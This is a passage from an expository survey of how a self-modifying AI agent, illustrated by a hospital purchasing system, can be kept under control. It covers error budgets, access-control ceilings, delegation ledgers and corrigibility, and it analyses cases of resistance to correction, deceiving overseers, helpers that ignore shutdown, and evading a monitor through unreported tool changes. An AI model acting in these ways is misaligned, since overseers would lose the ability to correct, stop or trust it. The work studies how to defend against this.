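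This trust has to survive statements designed to defeat it, such as "my future self will give this statement a probability below 50%". If the future self gives it exactly 50%, the statement is false. Given that exact future probability, a logical inductor therefore assigns the statement a very low probability, disagreeing with its future self. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns roughly 50%. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, the inductor avoids paradox because it has access to its future beliefs only with limited precision.

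Logical induction shows that an agent can trust its later beliefs without contradiction. But the guarantees hold in the long run and may not help with a particular rewrite in the near term. They also concern beliefs, not goals. For example, a future version of the purchasing system could estimate next month's demand for saline very accurately and use the estimate to order as little as it could get away with.

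In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) deal with choices as well as beliefs. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They then ask when an agent that maximises expected utility trusts its own later decisions. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

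In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, covering every situation it might meet. Such an agent provably never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. For any plan that does, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, because the agent can act as its modified self would have. If results depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good.

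The last condition is restrictive. A supplier that gave discounts only to systems running a certain company's model would violate it by rewarding the purchasing system for changing its code, even if its orders stayed the same. The theorem also doesn't cover ties, where the agent has no reason either to modify itself or not to. The paper calls the result "not very satisfying", mainly because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and so never has to trust a later self.

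A second version chooses one action at a time, which is closer to how a working system would have to operate. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it also chooses red and gets $5. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself.

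To prove that this version will not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such problem arises. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" because it comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good. They then try weaker assumptions, and they present all their results as preliminary sketches.

### The Axionic delegation theorem

David McFadzean's Axionic Agency papers, which are not peer-reviewed, include *IV.2 — Delegation Invariance Theorem (DIT)*. According to a reader's notes, the paper treats delegation as a kind of self-modification, so an agent cannot escape its commitments by appointing a helper to break them. The theorem states that every delegate the agent endorses, and every delegate those delegates endorse, keeps all the commitments the agent had at the start.

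The result follows almost immediately from the definitions. A change is admissible if all the agent's commitments still hold afterwards, and an agent of the relevant kind endorses only admissible changes, so all its commitments still hold after any change it endorses. In the same way, a hospital that defined an "approved supplier" as one that never delivers late could prove that approved suppliers never deliver late. The hospital would still have to find out which suppliers those were, and the agent still has to find out which changes are admissible.

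According to the notes, the theorem gives no practical way to check whether a change is admissible. The theorem also assumes that commitments keep their meaning. If the new version of the purchasing system took "vetted supplier" to mean any supplier with a website, it could buy from unvetted suppliers while keeping the wording of its promise.

In notes on an earlier paper, *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, which lists McFadzean and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 as its authors, the same reader discusses how an agent might check its changes. No program can decide correctly for every possible change whether it preserves what matters, so the paper accepts a verifier that never approves a bad change but sometimes rejects a good one. Such a verifier might reject every change, leaving the agent exactly as it was. The paper treats this as a limit on the agent's capability, not a loss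 of its sovereignty.

The hospital might disagree, because a system that rejected every change would also reject the hospital's own repairs if they needed the verifier's approval. According to the notes, the theory includes no claim that the agent will obey human commands. Notes on a later paper in the series, *IX.1 — Authority Beyond Persistence*, list conditions for passing authority to a successor, including that the transfer can be revoked until the successor starts. According to those notes, the paper contains no claims about safety.

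### Error budgets

Recent work replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system compares a proposed rewrite with the current version on sample tasks and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough. Each test has some chance of passing a bad rewrite, so the chance of adopting at least one grows as the system tests more rewrites.

Suppose the purchasing system considers 20 harmful rewrites, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of accepting at least one is about 64%. If the tests are not independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

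Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the total chance of error across all of the system's rewrites. The system gets an error budget, such as 5%, and each test uses up part of it. If 20 tests are planned, each could have a 0.25% chance of error. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

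The system does not have to set in advance how many rewrites it will test. It can allow an error chance of 5%/(k(k+1)) on test number k, which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total chance of error never exceeds 5%, however many tests it runs.

The arithmetic holds only if the system reserves each test's share of the budget before seeing the results, and counts failed and interrupted tests as well as successful ones. Each test must also be valid given everything that has happened so far, so the system cannot rerun a failed test on the same terms until it passes.

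Wu and colleagues therefore put the test program, its data and the budget records in a protected layer that no rewrite may change, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could replace its own proof searcher. Whoever can change the protected layer ultimately decides which rewrites are allowed. If the hospital's board controls that layer, it regains much of the control it lacked under the solo charter.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds an error budget into a working software agent. The underlying language model stays fixed, and the agent can change only a small add-on that steers the model and the software around it. "Anytime-valid" means the agent can check results as they arrive and stop at any point without making errors more likely than the budget allows. On 52 programming problems, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with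 one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another, though the choice of model still mattered most. Wu and colleagues point out that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe.

Error budgets require more evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a program tried to improve its settings for a set of numerical problems. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight samples, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With an error budget, no runs did, and the program solved slightly more of the problems. But it needed about nine times as many comparisons, and ordinary tests with a 5% error rate each did equally well with fewer.

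In simulations with random effects, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the system finished with lower performance because it also rejected a larger number of useful changes.

The tests become harder to pass as the budget shrinks. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is enough to detect an improvement:

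n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the average improvement on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the test's share of the error budget, and β is the chance of missing the improvement. Suppose a rewrite of the purchasing system improves its average score by 0.02, and the hospital accepts a 10% chance of missing the improvement. About 59,000 comparisons would be enough for the first test, and about 102,000 for the twentieth. A hospital that places a few thousand orders a month would wait a long time for that many new orders.

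Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence each test can provide is limited in a certain way, the expected number of accepted rewrites is finite. The system would eventually stop changing, much as the agent that began with T₇ ran out of axioms. The hospital could start a new budget, but the original 5% guarantee would no longer cover the system's whole life.

Even a valid test measures only the average of what the hospital chose to measure. A rewrite that saved a little money on almost every order but cancelled the saline once every few years could improve that average and pass.

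## The view that authority can be lent under a limit the agent cannot move

Computer-security researchers let an agent rewrite its code and appoint helpers, but they put a separate program between the agent and anything it could damage. They do not try to prove that the agent's next version will be good. A bad rewrite can still lead to bad choices, but only among actions that somebody has already permitted.

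South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, illustrate the idea with an agent that books flights. Its user could give it a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but the budget would hold only while the agent behaved reliably and nobody tricked it. They recommend using booking services that store the card securely and can enforce an explicit spending limit.

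The people who set the limit keep the final say, as the board does under the board charter. The agent decides only how to act within the limit.

### Whether a right can reach the wrong hands

A limit on one agent is simple to state, but once agents can create other agents and pass rights to them, it is hard to work out who could end up with which right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem for computers with many users.

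Their model is a table. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column to an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights to that object, such as reading or owning it. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command can check that certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give any user the right to read it.

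The "safety" question is whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Tripunitara and Li describe an easy case in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. In it, Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read, and only an owner who can already read a file may let others read it, so no sequence of commands ever gives anyone that right. Ownership can still spread, because anyone who creates a file owns it.

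Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every starting table and every set of commands. Rothstein outlines the proof in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (2005). In the proof, the table imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Subjects represent the squares of the tape, and rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's steps and create new subjects when it needs more tape. The designer can choose the commands so that a specific right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore determine whether any machine halts, and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

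Despite this result, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, or to find an algorithm that covers a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues found one such class, in which every command performs a single step, but admitted that it was not very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper and corrected them without overturning its main results. They also proved that the safety question remains undecidable under several other definitions of safety.

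The question remains undecidable even if people are forbidden to delete rights, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Stricter rules for passing rights on can make it decidable. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size.

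The hospital could easily create the difficult kind of system by letting the purchasing system write its own rules for what helpers may pass to each other. The hospital might then have no reliable way to find out whether the delivery company's agent could ever gain the right to change a supplier's bank details. In the 1976 model the commands stay the same, but Rule 3 lets the purchasing system rewrite its code, which makes the problem worse. The hospital would do better to choose rules that make the answer obvious and store them where the system cannot edit them.

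### How attenuation simplifies the question

Attenuation is a rule of this kind. Zhang and Zhang state it as an upper limit on what a delegate receives:

delegate's authority ⊆ delegator's authority ∩ authority allowed for the subtask

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common", and ⊆ means "lies within". If the purchasing system may order from forty suppliers and appoints a helper to buy gloves, the helper may order gloves from any of the forty that sell them. If the subtask calls for a supplier the system may not use, the helper may not use it either.

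Each appointment can only keep or remove authority, so everyone in a chain of delegates stays within the first grant. Nobody has to check every possible sequence of appointments to know this. It can still be difficult to determine which of the system's own rights might reach a particular helper. If the system may pay invoices, attenuation alone doesn't stop the glove buyer from receiving that right too. To prevent that, the limit for the buyer's subtask has to exclude paying invoices.

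Theorists have studied attenuation for decades as a way around the 1976 result. The reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes, after the 1976 paper, Ravi Sandhu's 1988 analysis of "acyclic attenuating schemes", a class of systems for which the safety question is decidable.

Common software for granting permissions was not designed for long chains of agents. *Overlaying Governance* discusses OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password. OAuth issues a token with a fixed list of permissions. A chain of agents would need several nested tokens, and agents can come up with actions that are not on the list. The paper's framework therefore limits which resources an agent may use, for example allowing access to proposals but not budgets, and checks the whole chain of delegation at each request.

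### A fixed ceiling with movable authority beneath it

Attenuation limits what passes from one agent to another, but a self-modifying agent also changes while it holds a grant. Zhang and Zhang deal with this by fixing three things when the user issues the grant:

- The *ceiling*, B, is the set of all effects that the agent may ever have under the grant.
- The *initial active authority* is the part of the ceiling that the agent may use at the start.
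- The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

A monitor outside the agent enforces all three. Suppose that the hospital's ceiling covers orders from forty vetted suppliers and that the purchasing system may start with ten of them. After a few months, the software proposes adding five more, one of which is not on the vetted list. Before any proposal takes effect, the monitor applies what Zhang and Zhang call a clamp:

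active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The unvetted supplier is outside B, so the system ends up with fourteen suppliers. The system may give up authority at any time. To gain authority, or to exchange one supplier for another, it must first meet the grant's conditions on evidence. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

The envelope specifies which changes to the system the grant allows. Suppose the vendor replaces the language model inside the purchasing system with another company's model. All the system's orders might stay below the ceiling, but the hospital never approved that model. If the envelope doesn't include a change of model, the monitor suspends the grant until somebody at the hospital renews it. If the system requests too much authority, the clamp only trims the request, and the grant continues.

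Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that might make a grant out of date. At the hospital, the system might:

- rewrite the instructions that guide its choices;
- gain a tool for making bank transfers;
- appoint a new helper;
- move from drafting orders to placing them;
- save a supplier's email as a standing instruction;
- switch off the log of its orders.

When the system moves from drafting to placing orders, its code and tools stay the same, so a check that only compared software versions would miss the change. Requiring a new grant whenever any byte changes would interrupt the system even for harmless repairs.

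### Why changes cannot enlarge the effects

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, no series of changes lets an agent have protected effects outside the ceilings its user issued. Protected effects are those that the monitor is there to control, such as payments. The basic argument is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ B

An action has no protected effects beyond those that the monitor identified in the request. The monitor admits a request only if it lies within the active authority, and the clamp keeps the active authority within B.

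Their full version, which also covers delegates, makes six assumptions:

1. *Complete mediation.* Every protected effect results from an action that the monitor admitted.
2. *A sound view.* Before each action, the monitor takes account of all relevant changes. It may overestimate what the agent could do under its grant but must never underestimate it.
3. *Sound admission.* The monitor admits an action only if the grant is current and has uses left, the request fits the grant, and everything the agent could do under the grant also fits. The agent's changes and delegates must be of kinds the grant allows, and the action must pass a check against the approved goal and phase of work.
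4. *Attenuating delegation.* No delegate receives more than its delegator has or its subtask allows, and chains of delegates are finite. A delegate on different terms needs a new grant from the user.
5. *Monitor integrity.* Nothing the agent does can alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log. Changes to them go through somebody with higher authority.
6. *One grant per action.* Each action must be valid under a single grant. An agent may not combine two grants to justify an action that neither permits.

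The proof is by induction on the number of admitted actions. Before the first action, there are no protected effects, by assumption 1. Each action adds only its own effects and belongs to one grant, by assumption 6. Assumptions 2, 3 and 5 together keep those effects within that grant. The clamp keeps the grant below its own ceiling, or attenuation keeps it below its delegator's grant. Since the chain of delegators is finite, following it upwards always leads to a ceiling that the user issued. The same reasoning applies to the next action, however many changes have happened in between.

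No step in the argument refers to how the agent reasons, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The purchasing system can adopt a successor that nobody understands, and the limit still holds if the assumptions do. Mistakes in the check on goals don't affect this result, because the monitor checks effects separately.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the monitor's record of a reporting tool shows that it only saves stock reports to a file. The purchasing system then installs a new version that also sends each report to a supplier, and the monitor receives no notice. Whenever the system asks to save a report, the monitor approves the request, and the supplier gets a copy. Zhang and Zhang use a similar case to prove that without a sound view, an agent can cause any number of effects outside its ceiling, even if all the other assumptions hold.

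Harmless changes can also combine into a harmful one. Adding a software package and then editing a settings file might together open a network connection, although the envelope permits both changes. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main open problem in their model. Before each action, their monitor would recheck what the agent could do, but no program can calculate this exactly for arbitrary code. The monitor therefore has to overestimate, and will sometimes stop a harmless agent.

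### Earning authority and losing it

Many companies give an agent more authority as it performs well. Zhang and Zhang accept this below a fixed ceiling, but warn that a good record does not guarantee security. Suppose the hospital sets a ceiling of 100,000 dollars a month, starts the purchasing system at 20,000, and adds 20,000 after each month without a late delivery. If the system can influence the delivery records, a compromised system could fake a good record, so the hospital should plan as if it had granted the full 100,000 on the first day. Starting low still limits the damage from ordinary mistakes.

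A tighter guarantee requires each increase in authority to depend on something the system cannot produce, such as the finance director's signature or an outside evaluator's test. If good performance eventually removes the limit, there is no ceiling to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang also recommend dropping permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while, because evidence accumulates and the active authority would otherwise tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there.

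Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's authority should also shrink when the evidence behind it no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets might need human approval for its trades during a crash. The authority can recover later, but never above a ceiling set by the agent's principal.

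An agent might get an order approved and then lose some of its authority while the order waits in a queue. Shajari's framework numbers each state of the agent's authority, raising the number whenever the authority changes. If the framework approved an order under number 41 and the current number is 42, the program that carries out orders rejects it, and the agent must apply again. At the hospital, this check would belong in the payment program, since an order does no financial harm until somebody pays for it.

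Shajari tested the framework with scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system. The tests show that the software can reject outdated orders in that system, but not how well the approach would work elsewhere. Shajari also points out that a written requirement is not a protection if no program can observe or enforce it. Many social and ethical requirements are of this kind.

### When one budget becomes two

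Zhang and Zhang leave open how to limit several successors together. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that successors can multiply a budget, as the hospital's ten helpers could. If an agent with a budget of 100 creates two harmless new versions of itself, a rule that checks one version at a time gives each of them the full 100, so together they can spend 200.

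Other permissions can combine in the same way. One version might keep the right to read patient records, and the other the right to send messages outside the hospital. Neither can leak a record alone, but they could do it by cooperating.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents that divides authority instead of copying it. It treats every launched version as a new "generation" with its own serial number, parent and share of the budget. At all times, the ledger enforces this rule:

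total already spent + unspent shares of all active generations ≤ original grant

Suppose the hospital issues a grant of 100,000 dollars for one month. The purchasing system spends some of it and then splits into two successors, one that buys for the wards and one for surgery. The figures below are in dollars.

| Event | Already spent | Unspent shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital issues the grant | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
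| The system spends 30,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| It splits into a ward buyer (40,000) and a surgery buyer (25,000) | 30,000 | 65,000 | 95,000 |
| The surgery buyer spends 10,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 | 95,000 |
| The hospital restores the surgery buyer's old code | 40,000 | 55,000 | 95,000 |

*Forking* is the split in the third row. Together, the successors may receive no more than the 70,000 dollars their parent had left, and here 5,000 of it goes to neither. The parent loses all its authority at the moment its successors gain theirs. To keep working alongside a new helper, the purchasing system would apparently have to continue as one of its successors.

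*Replacement* works the same way, with a single successor. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in one transaction. If these were two steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to place orders. While a replacement is pending, the ledger also blocks new spending by the old version, so it cannot use up money set aside for its successor.

*Rollback* means going back to earlier code. In the last row, the restored surgery buyer gets a new serial number and can receive at most the 15,000 dollars its predecessor had left. Restoring the code does not restore the money or the old approvals. If it did, an agent could spend its budget, return to an earlier version and spend it again.

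*Cutting off descendants* works because every generation's entry lists all its ancestors. When the hospital revokes a generation's authority, it adds that generation to a permanent list of cuts. The ledger then rejects any new action by a generation with a cut ancestor, so nobody has to find the descendants first. A version that was offline at the time fails the check when it next tries to place an order, but a delegate that acts outside the ledger's reach can keep running.

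If the hospital cuts off the original purchasing system, both buyers lose their authority. To reuse the ward buyer's code, the hospital must wait until every older generation in the group is inactive, then issue a new grant from a source the old system does not control. A second, permanent ceiling limits the authority the whole group can hold at any time, even under a new grant.

The ledger also prevents agents from approving themselves, because each successor needs approval from somebody its proposer does not control. Three copies of the purchasing system would not count as three independent reviewers, because whoever controls one presumably controls them all. Zhu and Wang's rules also forbid two generations to merge and pool their authority.

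Their proofs rest on ten assumptions. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, all protected effects must pass through a check, and each effect's description must include everything relevant. The records must be authentic, permanent and complete about ancestry. Every transaction must complete fully or not at all, and every transfer must match an exact approval that keeps the total within the limits. Reviewers must be independent, checks for cut ancestors must cover every action, and a repeated request must not count as a second purchase.

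### How well the ledger has performed

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases that they had written themselves. The correct answer was to allow the action in 14 cases and refuse it in 18. They ran each case through two command formats, and all 64 runs gave the expected answer. A separate checking program accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected all 28 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

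Zhu and Wang also tested crashes by stopping the program at 16 points during a replacement. It recovered to the state before the replacement 12 times and to the state after it 4 times, always with exactly one version active. In all 32 orderings of commands from two competing successors, exactly one successor won. Twelve checks of individual rules also passed.

Zhu and Wang compared the ledger with simplified versions of four other policies on 32 cases. The ledger gave the right answer in all 32. Letting any agent continue while its session lasted was right in 14, cancelling the grant after any change to the software in 18, and revoking authority along chains of delegation in 23. Checking each generation against a fixed ceiling came closest to the ledger, with 29.

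That small gap partly reflects the choice of cases. Twenty-four concern a change to a single agent, which a ceiling for each generation handles well. Only eight concern replacement, groups of agents, ancestry or attempts to cheat the approval process. The three cases the fixed ceiling got wrong involved copying a budget between siblings and misusing inherited authority, the problems the ledger should solve.

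The tests are small and artificial. Zhu and Wang designed the ledger, the cases, the correct answers and the simplified rivals, so a perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its design. The tests don't measure how often real agents would cause these problems or how much useful work the ledger would interrupt. Both authors list affiliations with Accentrust, a company in Vancouver, and with an American university.

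Zhu and Wang also tested the ledger with two public projects. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents by letting them edit their own code. They made one edit that they had written in advance, and did not run the program's open-ended search for improvements. The other was OurArk, whose software can create descendants of itself, and they used one descendant. In both tests, the ledger let the new version act and blocked the old one. Replaying the 32 cases with each project gave another 64 correct answers, but they all involved the same two descendants.

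The prototype also lacks features that a hospital would need. It does not verify who is sending a command. Only one active generation can hold a given permission, so the ward buyer and the surgery buyer couldn't both be allowed to order gloves. Zhu and Wang's theory allows shared permissions if the ledger counts the holders, but the prototype does not implement this.

### Effects the monitor does not see

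Critics can object that the guarantee covers only what passes through the monitor. The hospital's payment program can stop a $200,000 payment, but it cannot stop the purchasing system from promising a supplier next year's business by email. That promise might legally bind the hospital even though no money has moved.

Defenders can reply that the hospital chooses which channels the system has. It could withhold email or route every message through the monitor. Monitoring works well for payments, because a program can easily compare two numbers. Emails are harder to check, since the monitor would have to recognise a promise however the system worded it. The hospital could reduce the risk from missed promises by telling suppliers that only a signed purchase order is binding.

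The monitor can also fail. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee does not cover programming errors in the monitor or hidden channels of communication. A short payment program is easier to inspect than a language model, but a monitor that tracks tools, delegates and memory would be longer and harder to inspect.

### Harm below the ceiling

A purchasing system can do a lot of harm while staying within its limits. It could spend the whole 100,000 dollars on gloves and leave the hospital without bandages. It could also order no saline at all, and no ceiling would prevent this, because a ceiling cannot make an agent act.

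Some harms result from combining permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that reads a secret under one grant and sends a message under another. Both actions are within their limits, but the message might reveal the secret. Preventing this requires an additional system to track where information goes.

The usual reply is that a ceiling works alongside other safeguards and makes the worst case easier to estimate. If all payments pass through the monitor, the hospital knows it can lose at most 100,000 dollars a month in unwanted purchases, however badly the system reasons. It can then deal with the remaining dangers separately, for example by placing a standing order for saline that the purchasing system has no authority to cancel.

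The hospital could also lower the ceiling, but that would interrupt useful work and send more requests to the staff, who may begin approving them without reading them. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the right level, and they have not measured how often their monitor would stop legitimate work.

### Who may replace the ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the agent cannot change its ceiling, but the user can replace it by issuing a new grant. The user therefore has the final say over the agent's limits, and so holds the sovereignty. The agent may rewrite all its code and appoint any number of helpers without gaining that sovereignty.

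Under the board charter, this matches what the hospital wants if the payment program accepts a new limit only from the board. The solo charter doesn't fit the model because its Rule 4 lets the purchasing system change the spending limit. If the payment program reads its limit from the charter, the system can raise its own limit after thirty days. The hospital would have to keep the limit outside the charter, such as at the bank.

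Defenders of the view can accept this objection, since they never meant the agent to have final authority over itself. They hold that an agent can modify itself and delegate while final authority remains stable, because that authority belongs to somebody else. The view therefore does not answer whether an agent could govern itself safely.

People can still misuse the power to replace a limit, or act on bad advice when using it. The purchasing system cannot raise its own limit, but it writes the reports that the board reads when setting one. If a misleading report persuades the board to allow 200,000 dollars a month, the new grant is valid, and the monitor will enforce the higher limit as reliably as the old one.

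## The view that people keep the final say and every successor must accept it

A monitor can stop the purchasing system from overspending, but not from misleading the board to get a higher limit. Theorists of corrigibility want a system that has no reason to mislead anyone. They think people should keep the final say, and that the system should accept being corrected, rewritten or switched off and create only helpers and successors that accept this too.

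This view rules out sovereignty for the system. It is compatible with the board charter, because the board decides on every amendment, but not with the solo charter, because a system that decides alone could reject its own correction.

### Why a system might resist correction

Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps pursuing that goal. Suppose the purchasing system's goal is to save money, and the board wants to change it to keeping the wards supplied. The system would save less under the new goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands that the board never wanted savings to come first.

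Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or creates new systems.

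Soares and colleagues reject penalizing deception as a remedy because the system would still gain from misleading people in any way the penalty's definition missed, and so would have a reason to look for one. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but cannot, since a system more intelligent than they are might get around limits they thought were secure. The same criticism applies to relying on a ceiling alone.

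Another remedy is to leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. Soares and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It might study which drugs satisfy people most, and would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

### Five conditions for a shutdown button

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues imagine an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

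1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It has a reason to create subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the fourth condition, the other four might not protect anyone. Suppose the purchasing system stops as soon as the board orders it to, but last week it appointed a helper that ignores such orders. When the board stops the system, the helper keeps making purchases. Purchases could also continue after a shutdown order if a system that accepts shutdown had replaced itself with a version that doesn't.

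The second and third conditions are already hard to meet together. If the purchasing system expects 1,000 points from a normal month and only 10 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep the board from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 5,000 points, the system has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by placing an outrageous order. Soares and colleagues prove that setting the shutdown reward too low or too high creates these incentives.

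They then examine a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same score either way:

adjustment = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent adds this adjustment to its score whenever somebody presses the button. It will then shut down on command, and it won't give up any points to make the command more or less likely. But it won't give up any points to keep its helpers obedient either. Suppose the purchasing system is writing software for a delivery helper, and including a stop command would take time worth 50 points. If the helper can't be stopped, the shutdown score falls by 10,000 points.

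| | Helper obeys the stop command | Helper ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if nobody presses the button | 950 | 1,000 |
| Shutdown score before the adjustment | 0 | −10,000 |
| Adjustment | 950 | 11,000 |
| Final score if somebody presses the button | 950 | 1,000 |

The adjustment cancels the whole penalty, so the system leaves out the stop command to gain 50 points. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the penalty. Their own example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site.

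A coin toss illustrates another flaw in utility indifference. The agent gets 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected score if the button is unpressed is 10 points. Utility indifference gives it the same score if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore expects 10 points with the arm instead of 5 without it, and builds the arm. A purchasing system with this flaw might arrange its own shutdown whenever a delivery went wrong.

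Soares and colleagues also found a tension between the fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button won't use any resources to keep its helpers obedient. An agent that puts their obedience above everything else might use up its resources checking them again and again. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent with work in progress. For the purchasing system, it could mean canceling its open orders, finishing paying for them, or leaving them for the staff. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

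### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) claims to meet four of the conditions for nearly any goal and, with an extension, the condition about successors. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of "update", a change to the agent's goal. The agent should accept any update that people send through a designated channel.

The method first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort hiding its mistakes or disabling the update channel. It then rewards the agent for each action as if it had refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent accepts because it loses nothing by doing so and gains the bonus.

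The recursive version adds a penalty for creating agents that would resist updates. Hudson calls an agent's goal recursively corrigible if it gives no reason to resist updates and leads the agent to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too. The reward has two parts:

R_RC(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q_P(s, a₀) + δ·1[i = 1]

R_P(s, a, s′) = Q_G(s, a) − δ_P·1[a ∈ A_NRC]

The terms mean the following:

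- *s*, *a* and *s′* are the present situation, the action and the situation that follows. The small *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them.
- *Q_G(s, a)* is the total future reward that the original goal, G, assigns to taking this action and then continuing to pursue G.
- *A_NRC* is the set of actions that create agents whose goals are not recursively corrigible. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
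- *δ_P* is the penalty for such an action. It must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of Q_G, so that no benefit can outweigh it.
- *R_P* is the penalised goal, the original value minus any penalty.
- *Q_P(s, a₀)* is the action's value under the penalised goal if the agent refuses updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses.
- *δ* is the small bonus for accepting.

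In this version, the option to refuse also covers updates to the agent's helpers and successors. Otherwise a correctable helper would be worth less to the agent than one nobody could change.

Suppose that every value of Q_G for the purchasing system lies between 0 and 110, the penalty is 120 and the bonus is 1.

| Action | Original value if it refuses updates | Penalty | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting |
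|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order supplies directly | 100 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Block the board's messages, then order | 95 | 0 | 95 | 96 |
| Build a helper that accepts updates | 102 | 0 | 102 | 103 |
| Build a helper that resists updates | 105 | 120 | −15 | −14 |

The system builds the correctable helper and accepts updates, as the hospital wants. Under its original goal, it would have built the other helper.

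The transformed agent also considers only the reward for its present action. The value Q_G still takes distant results into account, so the agent can plan ahead. But the agent doesn't count on any later reward, so it loses nothing if an update replaces its goal tomorrow. It receives each reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that rewrites its goal comes too late to raise that reward. Hudson proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent has no reason to tamper with its goal.

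For the recursive version, Hudson proves that the goal is recursively corrigible and that, until somebody requests an update, the agent does as well as it would under the penalised goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that the agent's actions lead to the same results whatever its goal. A supplier that treated correctable systems better would break the second assumption, but in a way that helps the agent.

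The largest assumption is that somebody already knows which actions belong in A_NRC. Hudson leaves a full definition for later work and suggests that, for now, the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The purchasing system could get around that definition without training anything, for example by hiring another company's agent and telling it to ignore the board. If the system had to judge for itself whether a helper belonged in the set, it might also face the difficulty, due to Löb's theorem, that an agent has in vouching for its equal.

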